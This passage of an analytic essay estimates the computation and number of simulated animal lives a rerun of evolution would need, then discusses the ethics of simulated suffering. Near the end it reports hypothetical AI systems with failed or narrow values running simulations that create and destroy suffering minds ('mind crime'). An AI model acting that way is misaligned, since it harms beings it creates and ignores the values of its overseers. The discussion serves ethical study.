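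Carter's original pair of candidates were the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the human brain. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), which discusses both Carter and the survey of published lists, returns to similar candidates, with the genetic code and symbolic language in its subtitle. A hard step in the genetic code would matter little to a programmer, who can invent a code quickly. A hard step in language would be much worse for a rerun, because it would come after almost all the computation on animals had been done.

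If Mills and colleagues are right, rerunning evolution takes no extra computation to allow for luck. A programmer who knows which conditions mattered can set them from the start, for example by filling the simulated air with oxygen.

### Was human intelligence itself a hard step?

The transition from apes to humans took only about 6 million years, less than one per cent of the average gap between hard steps. In the LessWrong discussion *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil argues that this was too quick for the transition to have been a hard step. If such short gaps were typical, he reasons, Earth's history would need something like a hundred hard steps, which does not fit the rest of the record.

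Shulman and Bostrom draw the weaker conclusion that at most one hard step has occurred in those 6 million years. This is safer because the last hard step has to occur at some point, and the gap that matters is the one between it and the hard step before it. If human intelligence was the last of four hard steps, the chance that one of the other three also occurred in the preceding 6 million years is about 0.4 per cent. The chance that one occurred in the 600 million years since the first nervous systems is about 36 per cent.

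Erdil's argument works if human intelligence could start to evolve only once there were apes. A hard step would then have taken about a billion years on average, so taking less than a hundredth of that would be a strange coincidence. But if any animal with a flexible brain could have made the breakthrough, it could have come in many lineages over hundreds of millions of years, and it happened to occur in apes.

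A hard step could also have happened during what looks like gradual change. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a hypothetical brain with two parts. One improves easily by natural selection, while the other starts as a crude rule of thumb that works in a narrow range of situations. By luck, a much better version of the crude part appears, and natural selection keeps improving the easy part. Fossil skulls might then show steady growth before and after the lucky change, even though it was the most improbable event in the brain's history. Nobody has identified such a part, but skulls alone couldn't rule one out.

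### Luck as a multiplier

Erdil's first thought was that if a run of 10^41 FLOP has only a small chance of success, the total should be divided by that chance. Suppose intelligence requires three hard steps, each expected to take ten times as long as the habitable window. Each step then has about a one in ten chance of happening within the window, and all three have about a one in a thousand chance. They must also happen in the right order, which is one of six possible orders, so the chance falls to about one in 6,000. The exact figure is nearer one in 6,500, because each step's chance is slightly less than one in ten.

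A programmer who gave each simulated planet one window would need about 6,500 planets on average. At 10^41 FLOP per planet, the simulations would take about 6.5 × 10^44 FLOP, and the number of simulated lives would also rise about 6,500-fold.

She would need far less computation if she left a single simulated planet running. Life on Earth has to finish these steps before the Sun overheats the planet, but a simulated Sun doesn't have to get brighter. The three steps are expected to take ten windows each, so the whole run would take about 30 windows, or 3 × 10^42 FLOP.

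The AI researcher John Schulman argued in reply to Erdil that running *N* separate computations and keeping the best is much less useful than running one computation *N* times as long. A long run can build on its earlier progress, but a planet that passes two evolutionary steps and then runs out of time loses that progress. So if Earth was the lucky one among *N* planets, the correction to the compute estimate should be much smaller than a factor of *N*.

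Simulating many planets at once can take the same total computation if progress on one is copied to the others. With a thousand worlds, one will pass the first step after about a hundredth of a window, and the programmer can copy it over the other 999 and continue. Each step then takes ten windows of computation in total, so the three take 30, as before. But the programmer would have to recognise each breakthrough when it happened, perhaps long before it produced any visible intelligence.

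Schulman's point did not fully reassure Erdil, because in an infinite universe *N* could be arbitrarily large, and even a correction that grows very slowly with *N* would have no upper limit. To find a limit, he used Hanson's model of "grabby" aliens, civilisations that expand and visibly change the space they occupy. Hanson estimated that such civilisations begin about a billion light years apart. A cube of that width contains about 10^20 planets, so Erdil put the chance of success at about one in 10^20 per window of 10 billion years.

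Repeating single windows would then multiply the computation by 10^20. At 10^41 FLOP per window, the total would be 10^61 FLOP, which would take the planet-sized computer that Bostrom described about 300 billion years. With *N* hard steps, however, the chance of success grows as the *N*th power of the time available, so doubling the time multiplies the chance by 2^*N*. Erdil's rule of thumb is that one long run must be about 20/*N* orders of magnitude longer than a window. The table compares his rule with the expected run length if all the steps are equally hard.

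| Number of hard steps | Erdil's rule (windows) | Expected length of one run (windows) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^20 |
| 2 | 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^10 |
| 3 | 5 × 10^6 | 8 × 10^6 |
| 4 | 10^5 | 2 × 10^5 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 220 |
| 12 | 50 | 100 |

Erdil used ten steps, which he took to be Hanson's estimate, and got a correction factor of 100. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* gives Hanson's estimate as about six, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. It puts Erdil's correction at no more than six orders of magnitude, which would raise the total from 10^41 to at most 10^47 FLOP. Three steps would give a correction of nearly seven orders of magnitude, but that difference is small by the standards of this subject.

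According to the same review, Erdil thought there might be no need for a correction. In his view, everything that matters for general intelligence developed within the last 10 million years, while the last hard step, if the steps were evenly spaced, would have been about 300 million years ago. As already described, though, human intelligence may itself have been the last hard step.

The limit of six orders of magnitude also assumes that the steps were about equally hard. The dates don't support this assumption, because hard steps that all succeed within the window tend to be spaced the same way however hard each one was. Suppose again that there are three steps, but that two are expected to take ten windows each and the third 1.7 × 10^17. One planet in 10^20 would still succeed, as Hanson's model requires, and its dates would look the same as before. But a single long run would need about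 10^17 windows instead of 8 million.

Long runs save the most computation when there are several hard steps, but a rerun of animal evolution may contain only one. The origin of life and the first complex cells came before nervous systems, so they did not depend on the computation in animals' brains. If human intelligence was the only hard step since then, and it was expected to take a thousand windows, one planet in a thousand would succeed. A single long run would also need about a thousand windows, so the programmer would save nothing by running one world for longer. If human intelligence was not a hard step either, she would not need to correct for luck.

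A reader of Erdil's post suggested that evolution might equally have been unlucky, so luck would only widen the range of estimates, perhaps by a factor of ten either way. Erdil replied that bad luck is a poor explanation because, if evolution usually did better than it did on Earth, we should have seen aliens by now. He conceded that all the good luck could have been in an early step, such as the origin of life, which computers don't have to repeat.

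Running one world for a long time is sometimes the worst choice. Shulman and Bostrom describe a dead end that cannot be detected with the hard-steps model. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly and easily, but that only one design in a thousand can be extended to human intelligence, and that whichever design appears first fills the available niches and keeps the others out. Planets that started with a good design would reach intelligence on an ordinary schedule, and the rest would never reach it. A programmer who left one world running would fail 999 times in a thousand, however long she waited. She would do better to start about a thousand worlds and abandon the ones that stopped improving. Unless she knew which kind of luck Earth had, she would have to divide her computing power between running worlds for longer and starting new ones.

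## How much of evolution could a rerun skip?

The totals so far are for rerunning animal evolution at full size, including worms. Someone who wanted only intelligence would not do that, because evolution had no goal and much of its selection acted on traits that have nothing to do with thinking.

Shulman and Bostrom list inefficiencies in evolution that they would expect an engineer to avoid. A good deal of selection goes into an arms race between immune systems and parasites that neither side wins. Lethal mutations recur because a genome holds no record of changes that killed every earlier carrier. Natural selection makes no use of similarities between mutations, whereas a programmer who saw fifty similar changes fail would stop trying that kind.

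Intelligence also uses energy and slows growth, and these drawbacks can outweigh its benefits. An animal in a deadly environment may die before it benefits from learning. When selection for intelligence is weak, each improvement spreads slowly, which delays any later improvement that builds on it. A species can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse, though larger changes could lead to a better one. An engineer could get past it by temporarily allowing more variation or by setting a series of gradually harder tests.

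Cotra's suggestions of smaller populations and less noisy tests would avoid two more kinds of waste. The size of an animal population depends on how many animals its habitat can feed, not on how many a search needs, and luck strongly affects which animals survive. Suppose animals leave one surviving offspring each on average, with the actual number varying by chance, and two variants differ in that average by 1 per cent. About 10,000 animals of each variant would be needed to bring the random error in the average down to 1 per cent. If a designed test scored each animal with a random error of 10 per cent, 100 of each would be enough.

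Shulman and Bostrom say they can't estimate even roughly how much computation these shortcuts would save, and that the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. They think a straightforward rerun might need a reduction of as many as 30 orders of magnitude to become practical.

The largest of these savings can't apply to the smallest totals. Taking 25 orders of magnitude off Cotra's 10^41 FLOP leaves 10^16, which is about ten seconds of one human brain at 10^15 FLOP/s. Testing the finished product would take more than that. The same saving reduces the total for the most detailed neurons from 4 × 10^51 FLOP to 4 × 10^26, about the size of the largest AI training run of 2025.

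Some of the waste also isn't in the FLOP totals. An embryo that dies of a lethal mutation before it grows neurons adds to the number of lives but almost nothing to the computation.

### Bits per generation

Population genetics gives a firmer basis for estimating how short a rerun could be, because several authors have calculated how fast selection can add information to genomes.

One bit of information halves the number of possibilities. A DNA letter is one of four, so specifying it takes two bits, and the 3 × 10^9 letters of the human genome could hold at most 6 × 10^9 bits. The real amount is probably far lower. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) defines this amount by comparing evolution with and without selection. If the same population evolved many times under identical conditions, the letters that selection held in place would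 come out the same each time and carry two bits each, while letters that came out at random would carry none. Less than 15 per cent of the human genome is under detectable selection. The paper's worked example assumes a tenth of the genome's maximum information, or 6 × 10^8 bits, which is also the target used below.

In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura made an early calculation of how fast selection can add genetic information. When a better version of a gene replaces an old one, carriers of the old version leave fewer young, and a species can only sustain so much of this loss at a time. Kimura assumed a difference in growth rate equivalent to the fittest type leaving about 22 per cent more young than the average, which gives 0.29 bits per generation (the base-2 logarithm of 1.22). Over the 500 million years since the Cambrian, this adds up to about 10^8 bits. In 1995 R. P. Worden also derived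 a limit set by the strength of selection, typically a small fraction of a bit per generation.

The physicist David MacKay then found that sex lets a population gain information much faster. In his model, the fitter half of the offspring survive, and every position in the genome adds to fitness separately. With mutation alone, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. With recombination, which shuffles two parents' genes in their offspring, the number of bits it can gain per generation is roughly the square root of the genome's size.

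For example, if genomes have 10,000 positions, each either right or wrong, random genomes have about 5,000 right, with a typical spread of 50 either way. Keeping the better half raises the average by about 40. Shuffling the survivors' genes spreads out the number of right positions again, so the next round of selection gains nearly as much. Without shuffling, mutation is the only source of new variation, and most random changes to a good genome make it worse.

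Hledík and his colleagues proved a more general limit. Selection biases the choice of parent at each birth by some number of bits, which they call the cost of selection. The most information a population can gain per generation is this number multiplied by the number of births, and doubled if selection acts on both parents. In their example, 10^4 animals with selection on both parents and a bias of 0.03 bits can gain at most 600 bits per generation. A bias of that size corresponds to animals typically leaving 10 to 20 per cent more or fewer young than average.

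| Limit | Bits per generation | Generations for 6 × 10^8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura's standard rate | 0.29 | 2 × 10^9 |
| MacKay, mutation only | about 1 | 6 × 10^8 |
| MacKay, with recombination | about 24,000 | about 25,000 |
| Hledík and colleagues, one parent | 300 | 2 × 10^6 |
| Hledík and colleagues, two parents | 600 | 10^6 |

At one generation a year, the 600 million years since the first nervous systems were long enough under every limit in the table except Kimura's. Kimura and Worden got such low limits because they left out chance, and so in effect considered only strong selection. Strong selection is inefficient. For a new gene version to be certain to spread from one carrier to the whole population in a single generation, only that carrier could breed, and the population would gain one bit per unit of cost. With weak selection on many positions at once, it can gain up to *N*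 bits per unit, where *N* is the population size.

The newer limit also sets a minimum number of lives. The number of births is the number of generations times the population size, and the population size cancels out. The minimum is therefore the number of bits divided by twice the cost of selection, or 6 × 10^8 / 0.06 = 10^10 births. A programmer who discarded half of each generation would raise the cost to one bit and lower the minimum to 3 × 10^8 births.

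About 10^30 animals have lived, which is some 10^20 times this minimum of roughly 10^10 births for one genome. Many of those births were in other species, but even if each of the 7.7 million animal species alive today needed 10^10 births of its own, the total would be under 10^17.

The floor is far too low to serve as an estimate. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that the human genome gained a tenth of its capacity in a million generations, because some selection was strong and inefficient, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains. A programmer can't make up the difference just by selecting harder. Beyond a certain point, stronger selection brings quicker gains at first but smaller ones in the long run, because it uses up the genetic variety that later gains depend on.

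It is also unclear how many of the bits matter for intelligence, since the target covers livers and skin as well as brains. *The use of information theory in evolutionary biology* (2011) treats the information in genes and the complexity of evolved brains as separate topics, each needing its own measure. Biologists have not settled on a measure of the information that selection creates. Peck (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, proposes a new one based on how much an organism's form tells us about its environment, and vice versa.

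### Eighty-eight bits

Hledík and his colleagues also simulated the evolution of a small population, which provides a useful calibration. The population had 40 individuals, each with 1,000 positions that could hold a helpful or an unhelpful version of a gene. Each helpful version raised fitness by 1 per cent. Parents bred in proportion to their fitness, the simulation shuffled their genes at random, and each position had a 1 in 2,000 chance of mutating.

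The population started with about 500 helpful versions per individual out of 1,000 and settled at about 670, a level the paper measures as 88 bits of information. The run allowed 5,000 generations for settling, or 200,000 organism-lives, which is about 2,300 lives per bit. At that rate, 6 × 10^8 bits would take about 1.4 × 10^12 lives.

There are good reasons not to trust that extrapolation. The population evolved for another 200,000 generations, or 8 million lives, but its information stayed about level because mutation undid gains as fast as selection made them. The number of lives per bit therefore depends on when one stops counting. The test was also very easy. Each helpful version raised fitness whatever the other 999 positions held, so a small improvement was always available, whereas genes that build a brain work in combination. The programmers also knew the right answer in advance,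 and nobody can specify the best brain beforehand. Scoring one individual meant adding up 1,000 numbers, so scoring the first 200,000 individuals took about 2 × 10^8 operations, less than a second on an ordinary computer. Scoring an animal by what its brain can do takes far more.

### Ten thousand ancestors

A lineage replay follows only our own ancestors. Suppose that 10^4 individuals were alive at any time, each lived one year, and the line ran for 600 million years, for a total of 6 × 10^12 organism-lives. The figure of 10^4 is the usual estimate of the human effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which chance would matter as much as it did in the real one. Real populations are usually larger. A one-year generation is a compromise between worms that live for weeks and apes that live for decades, and Cotra also puts the average at several months or years.

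*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* distinguishes what evolution took from what people would need to run an evolution-like search with modern technology, and notes that critics of the anchor rarely do this. The lineage count estimates what people would need, because no period of history had only 10^4 animals. The illustration has at least four weak points.

Chance weakens selection in small populations, but they can still evolve a long way when many mutations each help a little. Selection starts to outweigh chance when a mutation's advantage multiplied by the population size is around one. Among 10^4 animals, chance therefore mostly decides the fate of any mutation that improves reproduction by less than 0.01 per cent. Mutations with larger advantages often disappear too. In a population of 100, a new mutation with a 3 per cent advantage takes over only about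 6 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for a mutation that has no effect. In the simulation of 40 individuals, each helpful variant was also too weak to take over reliably, but a thousand of them together shifted the population a long way.

**Rare combinations.** If a letter of DNA mutates once in 10^8 births, roughly the human rate, a population of 10^4 gets a mutation at a particular letter every 10,000 generations, which is quick on this timescale. But two particular mutations that help only together, and have to occur in the same birth, turn up once in 10^16 births. A population of 10^4 would wait 10^12 generations for them, over 1,000 times longer than the run. The wait is shorter if the first mutation persists until the second joins it. The programmer could raise the mutation rate, but then selection has more errors to remove. Without recombination, a population can keep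 only about ln(*N*)/*μ* bits, where *N* is the population size and *μ* is the mutation rate. For 10^4 individuals, that is about 9 × 10^8 bits at the human rate and 9 × 10^6 at a rate 100 times higher.

**Neighbours.** If each of the 10^4 ancestors ate ten small creatures a day, the run would include about 2 × 10^16 prey, several thousand times the number of ancestors. A simple food supply could replace the prey, but a parasite or a rival that evolves in response is harder to replace. Cotra describes getting rivals without simulating other species, by having many copies of an AI agent compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds for years of simulated time. She hopes this would reproduce the pressure early humans put on one another, when being slightly cleverer than their neighbours helped them make allies and deceive enemies. OpenAI has tried a very small version, in which teams of at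 least two agents played hide-and-seek and found strategies nobody had taught them.

We know which lineage led to humans only because it already happened. An early worm's descendants evolved in many directions, and a programmer who starts with one population of worms has no reason to expect it to evolve toward humans. A good enough selection test might steer it that way. Otherwise, she might have to run many lineages and drop the failures. Running one for each of the 7.7 million animal species alive today would take about 5 × 10^19 lives.

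### Starting from a later animal

Cotra's evolution anchor starts from something like a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells. A rerun could start later and skip any hard steps before that point. How much computation this would save depends on which animals the rerun includes.

A full replay assumes that the number of animals hardly changes over time, so starting 300 million years ago cuts the total in half, and starting 100 million years ago cuts it to a sixth. In a lineage replay, the later animals take up nearly all the computation because their brains are much larger. In the next table, 10^4 animals are alive throughout each period, all with the same brain. The worm and mouse figures and the 10^15 FLOP/s for a human are Cotra's.

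| Period | Brain assumed for every animal | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| The last 600 million years | Worm, 10^4 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^24 |
| The last 100 million years | Mouse, 10^12 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^31 |
| The last 6 million years | Human, 10^15 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^33 |

Simulating the 6 million years from apes to humans would take more computation than simulating everything before them, even if all 10^4 animals in the replay had had a mouse's brain since the first neurons. Starting a lineage replay from an ape instead of a worm would therefore save very little computation, though it would skip 99 per cent of the generations. The whole replay would take about 2 × 10^33 FLOP, which is around 50 million times less than Cotra's estimate of 10^41 but still about a million times more than the largest training runs of 2026 probably used.

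A programmer who started from the wiring diagram of *C. elegans* would also need an artificial genome that builds the network, because the diagram can't evolve by itself. Small mutations in that genome would have to make small and sometimes useful changes to the network. The simulated network would also have to keep any property of real neurons that later evolution depended on.

The number of lives needed also depends on the choice of genome. Cotra notes that evolution searched among small genomes that code for large brains. If a programmer instead used a separate bit to specify each of a human brain's 10^14 connections, the minimum number of births at a cost of 0.03 would rise from 10^10 to nearly 2 × 10^15. Cotra doubts that researchers could soon design anything as compact as a genome. Ordinary neural networks perform between one and 100 operations per adjustable number at each step, while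 a genome-like design would have to perform millions.

### Tests shorter than a lifetime

Natural selection tests an animal over its whole life. If an hour of testing could replace each simulated year, the computation would fall by a factor of almost 9,000, from the 2 × 10^33 FLOP in the last row of the table to about 2 × 10^29.

Whether an hour-long test is enough depends on the ability being tested. A program's reflexes show up within seconds. Cotra thinks evolution most likely spent hundreds of millions of generations improving the ability to learn new skills quickly. Telling which of two similar animals learns better may take about as long as the learning itself, which is her main reason for giving some weight to tests that last for months or years.

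She also suggests ways around the problem. People could judge early behaviour by whether it usually leads to good results later, as adults do when they praise children for brushing their teeth. A skill learned on short tasks might carry over to longer ones. The computer also doesn't have to simulate the brain for the whole test. If a simulated squirrel buries its nuts in an afternoon and the outcome depends on the winter, the computer can skip the brain until spring and simulate just the weather, which takes much less computation.

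OpenAI used ordinary machine learning to train a program to play the computer game DOTA, having it plan only about two minutes ahead in matches that take about 20 minutes. It beat strong human players, mostly through fast and precise fighting, but its overall strategy was mediocre. A population bred on short tests could likewise become very good at whatever fits into the test but remain mediocre at longer-term strategy.

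A mixture of short and long tests might avoid this, but a few long tests can take up most of the computation. Cotra modelled tests lasting from one second to a billion seconds, about 32 years. Suppose each kind of test is ten times longer than the one before, and 80 per cent of tests are the shortest kind, 80 per cent of the remainder are the next shortest, and so on. The average test then lasts about 15 minutes. If the share at each stage is 20 per cent, the average is about 4.4 years, longer than most of our ancestors lived.

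## How many simulated lives would a rerun contain?

Dividing a total in FLOP by the computation that one life takes gives a number of lives:

Lives = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP/s per animal × average lifespan in seconds)

At Cotra's 10,000 FLOP/s, simulating a worm that lives for three weeks (1.8 million seconds) takes 1.8 × 10^10 FLOP, so her 10^41 FLOP would be enough for about 5 × 10^30 worm lives. Simulating a human brain at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, the 32 years she allows for an infant to reach peak productivity, takes 10^24 FLOP. The same 10^41 FLOP would therefore be enough for 10^17 of these human lifetimes, which is about a million times the number of people who have ever lived but some 50 trillion times fewer than the number of worm lives.

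The largest published training run of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to simulate 500 human lifetimes or 3 × 10^16 worm lives. At the 10^12 FLOP per joule of current chips, simulating a worm's life takes about a fiftieth of a joule, so a kilowatt-hour is enough for 200 million worm lives. These figures hold only if simple neuron models are good enough. With Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, a worm's life takes about 36,000 times as much computation.

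### Lives, animal-years and neuron-years

A count of lives gives the same weight to a worm that dies after a day and an ape that lives for forty years. It therefore helps to count animal-years (one animal alive for one year) and neuron-years (one neuron in a living animal for one year) as well.

The next table gives all three for reruns of different sizes. The full replay has Cotra's 10^21 worms over 10^16 seconds, each with 302 neurons and a three-week life. The two rows below it allow for luck, one by Erdil's factor of 100 and the other by a factor of a million, the upper limit in his critics' review. The trimmed run keeps one worm in ten billion, which saves ten orders of magnitude, the middle figure of those Shulman and Bostrom mention. The lineage replay has 10^4 ancestors at a time, each living one year, for 600 million years.

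| Rerun | FLOP | Lives | Animal-years | Neuron-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | 10^41 | 5 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^29 | 10^32 |
| Full replay, 100 times longer | 10^43 | 5 × 10^32 | 3 × 10^31 | 10^34 |
| Full replay, a million times longer | 10^47 | 5 × 10^36 | 3 × 10^35 | 10^38 |
| Trimmed run | 10^31 | 5 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^19 | 10^22 |
| Lineage replay | 2 × 10^33 | 6 × 10^12 | 6 × 10^12 | 6 × 10^21 |

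Adding copepods, insects, fish and the rest to the full replay would raise the totals to at most 6 × 10^30 lives and 5 × 10^32 neuron-years.

The lineage replay takes 200 times as much computation as the trimmed run but contains about 90 million times fewer lives. Nearly all its computation goes into the last 6 million years, when its animals have human-sized brains, while the trimmed run simulates only worms.

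The lineage figure leaves out the ancestors' prey. If each ancestor ate ten animals a day, including the prey would add roughly 2 × 10^16 lives, increasing their number several thousandfold. Simulating each animal with a worm's nervous system and a three-week life would take about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, or one part in five million of the total computation.

### Why a low FLOP figure does not mean few lives

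The next table starts from the full replay and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | FLOP | Lives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^41 | 5 × 10^30 |
| Simpler neurons, at 1 FLOP/s each | 3 × 10^39 | 5 × 10^30 |
| Chips that use a tenth of the energy per operation | 10^41 | 5 × 10^30 |
| A tenth as many worms | 10^40 | 5 × 10^29 |
| Tests of one day instead of three weeks, same number of worms | 5 × 10^39 | 5 × 10^30 |
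| Tests of one day, same total computation | 10^41 | 10^32 |

Only a smaller population reduces both the number of lives and the amount of computation. Simpler neurons and shorter tests can save a lot of computation without reducing the number of animals, and better chips make the run cheaper without changing either number.

A saving of ten orders of magnitude can therefore leave very different numbers of simulated lives. The most detailed neuron model that Shulman and Bostrom consider takes about 10^10 times as much computation as the simplest one, so a programmer who switched from the first to the second would save ten orders of magnitude and still simulate all 5 × 10^30 worms. If she instead started from 10^41 FLOP and cut the population and the length of the tests by a factor of 100,000 each, each worm would live for about 18 seconds and the run would contain 5 × 10^25 lives, 100,000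 times as many as the trimmed run in the first table.

Short tests also tend to increase the number of animals because they measure each animal less precisely. If an animal's score averages many independent trials, its random error shrinks with the square root of the length of the test. A test one-hundredth as long then has ten times the error, so the programmer needs 100 times as many animals to measure a difference equally well. The total computation stays the same.

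An animal that the programmer deletes after a one-day test counts as one life in these figures. The count is less clear if she saves the animal's state and starts many later tests from it. The animal in each test then has different experiences, so it seems natural to count each as a life, but they all share one childhood, which the computer simulated only once. People also disagree about whether running exactly the same program twice produces twice as much experience or no more than running it once.

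### Heads, neurons and thresholds

If simulated animals can have experiences, anyone who cares about them has to decide how much each one counts. The simplest rule is to count every animal equally. Another is to weight animals by their number of neurons, so that a year of human life counts as much as a year of life for about 300 million worms. A third is to count only animals that meet some criterion, such as having a backbone.

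The next table applies these rules to three of the reruns. The full replay now includes every animal group in the earlier population surveys, and the trimmed run keeps one in ten billion animals from each group. In the lineage replay, our ancestors are vertebrates for about the last 500 million years and mammals for the last 200 million.

| What counts | Full replay | Trimmed run | Lineage replay |
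|---|---|---|---|
| Every animal (lives) | 5 to 6 × 10^30 | 5 to 6 × 10^20 | 6 × 10^12 |
| Every neuron (neuron-years) | 10^32 to 5 × 10^32 | 10^22 to 5 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^21 |
| Arthropods and vertebrates (lives) | 3 × 10^28 to 4 × 10^29 | 3 × 10^18 to 4 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^12 |
| Vertebrates (lives) | 3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^12 |
| Mammals and birds (lives) | 6 × 10^19 to 3 × 10^20 | 6 × 10^9 to 3 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^12 |

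The full replay is the largest under every counting rule because it contains everything in the other two. The order of the other two depends on the rule. By number of individuals, the trimmed run is about 90 million times larger than the lineage replay, which follows only our ancestors. By number of neurons, the trimmed run is only about two to eight times as large, a small gap given the uncertainties. If only mammals and birds count, the lineage replay has at least 60 times as many lives as the trimmed run. Someone who counts every worm would therefore see the lineage replay as far less harmful than the trimmed run, while someone who counts only warm-blooded animals would see it as worse.

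Weighting by neurons is popular partly because it gives a plausible ranking of worms, mice and people. Adam Shriver objects to it in *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn't Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight*, published in 2022 by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of helping animals. He argues that neuron counts predict intelligence only loosely across species, that it isn't clear why intelligence should make pain matter more, and that studies of human brains don't show that people with more neurons in the relevant areas feel more intense pain. He accepts neuron counts as one consideration among several. Weighting by neurons would also rank an African elephant above a person, because the elephant has about three times as many neurons, most of them in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement.

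In the simplest models, one simulated unit represents a whole group of neurons, so the programmer could count either the units or the neurons they represent. Weighting each animal by the computation it takes would make the moral total proportional to the FLOP total. A worm with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons would then count 36,000 times as much as one that behaved identically with simple neurons, and making the code more efficient would reduce the animals' moral weight.

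### Worms, mites and insects

Most of the disagreement over the count concerns animals with very small nervous systems. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, launched by a group of scientists and philosophers in April 2024, states that there is at least a realistic possibility of conscious experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects, octopuses and their relatives, and crustaceans such as crabs. In 2022, Matilda Gibbons and her colleagues reviewed research on pain in insects and found strong evidence for it in adult flies and cockroaches, using criteria such as whether the animal weighs an injury against other needs.

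The declaration names only a tiny fraction of the animals in a full replay. Fewer than one animal in 2,000 is an insect, mites and springtails belong to other groups, and copepods are crustaceans but not close relatives of crabs. The words "at minimum" mean that the list is not exhaustive, but there is much less evidence about the other animals.

Nematodes are even further from the named groups. *C. elegans* pulls away from heat and harmful chemicals, and can learn to avoid the smell of bacteria that made it ill. It is unknown whether the worm feels anything when it reacts this way. People who think feeling needs a central system that compares different kinds of information will doubt that 302 neurons are enough, but those who think a simple signal of harm is enough will not. Researchers have had the worm's complete wiring diagram since 1986, so the disagreement is about what suffering requires.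 Sotala and Gloor list that among the major open questions. The simpler the processes that can suffer, the more likely someone who doesn't care about suffering is to create large numbers of them by accident.

Setting a threshold also requires deciding how to handle uncertainty. If someone gives nematodes a one in a million chance of feeling anything and multiplies the number of lives by that chance, the 5 × 10^30 worms in a full replay count as 5 × 10^24 lives, more than ten times the number of fish. The fish would count for more only if the chance were below about one in 17 million. Many people distrust this kind of reasoning because the answer depends on multiplying a huge number by a small, almost arbitrary one. But a firm threshold treats the chance as exactly zero for every animal below it, and nobody has evidence for that either.

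### Animals that die young

Female dust mites live for at most 70 days and lay 60 to 100 eggs. Reducing Suffering notes that in a stable population all but two of those offspring die before they reproduce, perhaps painfully. Suppose a mite lays 80 eggs and all of them hatch, but 78 of the young die after one day and the other two live for 70 days. The ones that die young make up 97.5 per cent of the lives but only 36 per cent of the animal-days.

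The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1995 that nature probably contains more suffering than enjoyment because most animals die before they can breed. The philosopher Oscar Horta and Tomasik have also argued from the number of young that die. In 2019 Ng and Zach Groff found an error in Ng's model. Most animals do die before they can breed, but the corrected model does not settle whether there is more suffering or enjoyment. In that model, a higher rate of failure to reproduce can raise or lower average welfare, depending on the species.

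The programmer of a simulation partly decides how its animals die. If she scores a thousand variants and keeps a hundred, the computer stops running the other nine hundred, which need not involve hunger or injury. If survival determines which animals reproduce, they starve, fall ill and get eaten, because selection works through those events. A programmer who wants a faithful copy of natural history would need selection by survival, while one who only wants intelligence could use scoring.

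She can also avoid some early deaths altogether, by using fewer animals and by not repeating mutations that have killed every earlier embryo.

### What writers on suffering say about simulated evolution

Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as something that could lead to severe suffering that dwarfs all the suffering in Earth's history. A single full replay would contain about as many animals as Earth's history did, and so about as much suffering if simulated animals feel what real ones did. It would therefore not be an s-risk, but a replay run 100 or a million times longer to allow for luck would be, and so would a large number of separate replays.

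A lineage replay would fall far short of the scale these writers have in mind unless it included the prey or many parallel lineages. Sotala and Gloor cite 68 billion animals slaughtered for food in 2012, and at that rate farmers would slaughter as many animals in 90 years as a lineage replay contains.

Sotala and Gloor class the simulation of evolution as "mind crime", a term from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligent AI studying psychology or sociology might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, put them in various situations to see what they do, and then destroy them. Sotala and Gloor extend the idea to simulated wild animals.

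They list several ways mind crime could come about, and two of these fit a rerun of evolution well. An AI might care only about humans, or only about minds sufficiently like ours, and nearly every mind in a rerun would belong to another species. Or an attempt to give the AI human values might fail and leave it indifferent to suffering, so that it would run whatever simulations served its goals. A third possibility, creating minds to threaten an opponent who cares about them, doesn't need evolution, since an extortionist could make suffering minds directly.

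The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes incidental s-risks, which are unintended consequences of pursuing large-scale goals, from agential ones, which come from beings who intend harm, and natural ones, which happen without anyone's intervention. Wild-animal suffering on other planets would be a natural s-risk, but the same suffering inside a rerun would be incidental, because somebody would have chosen to run the simulation for another reason.

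Tomasik expects simulations beyond reruns of Earth. Scientists might run even more simulations of organisms that never existed, to explore what kinds of minds are possible. He imagines decillions of learning programs self-aware enough to feel pain and pleasure. One decillion is 10^33, about 200 times the number of lives in a full replay. He adds that post-humans might also simulate nature because they find it beautiful, or keep simulated pets. In a separate essay, Tomasik (2014) considers wild animals in virtual worlds alongside two other ways of spreading them, terraforming Mars and sending microbes to other planets.

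He expects the total to be large because life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's light, and a civilisation that captured more could run many orders of magnitude more computation than biology does. He thinks more computation would probably mean more suffering, unless very little of that computation involved suffering. He puts the probability that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70 per cent. This is a personal estimate that covers much more than simulated evolution, and he says he remains uncertain whether colonisation would increase or reduce suffering.

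*Animals and Longtermism* (Horta and Rozas, 2024) argues that people who care about the long-term future should care about all sentient beings in it, not only humans and their descendants. A rerun would be an extreme test of that view, since humans would make up a negligible share of its lives.

### Why there might be few such runs, or little suffering in them

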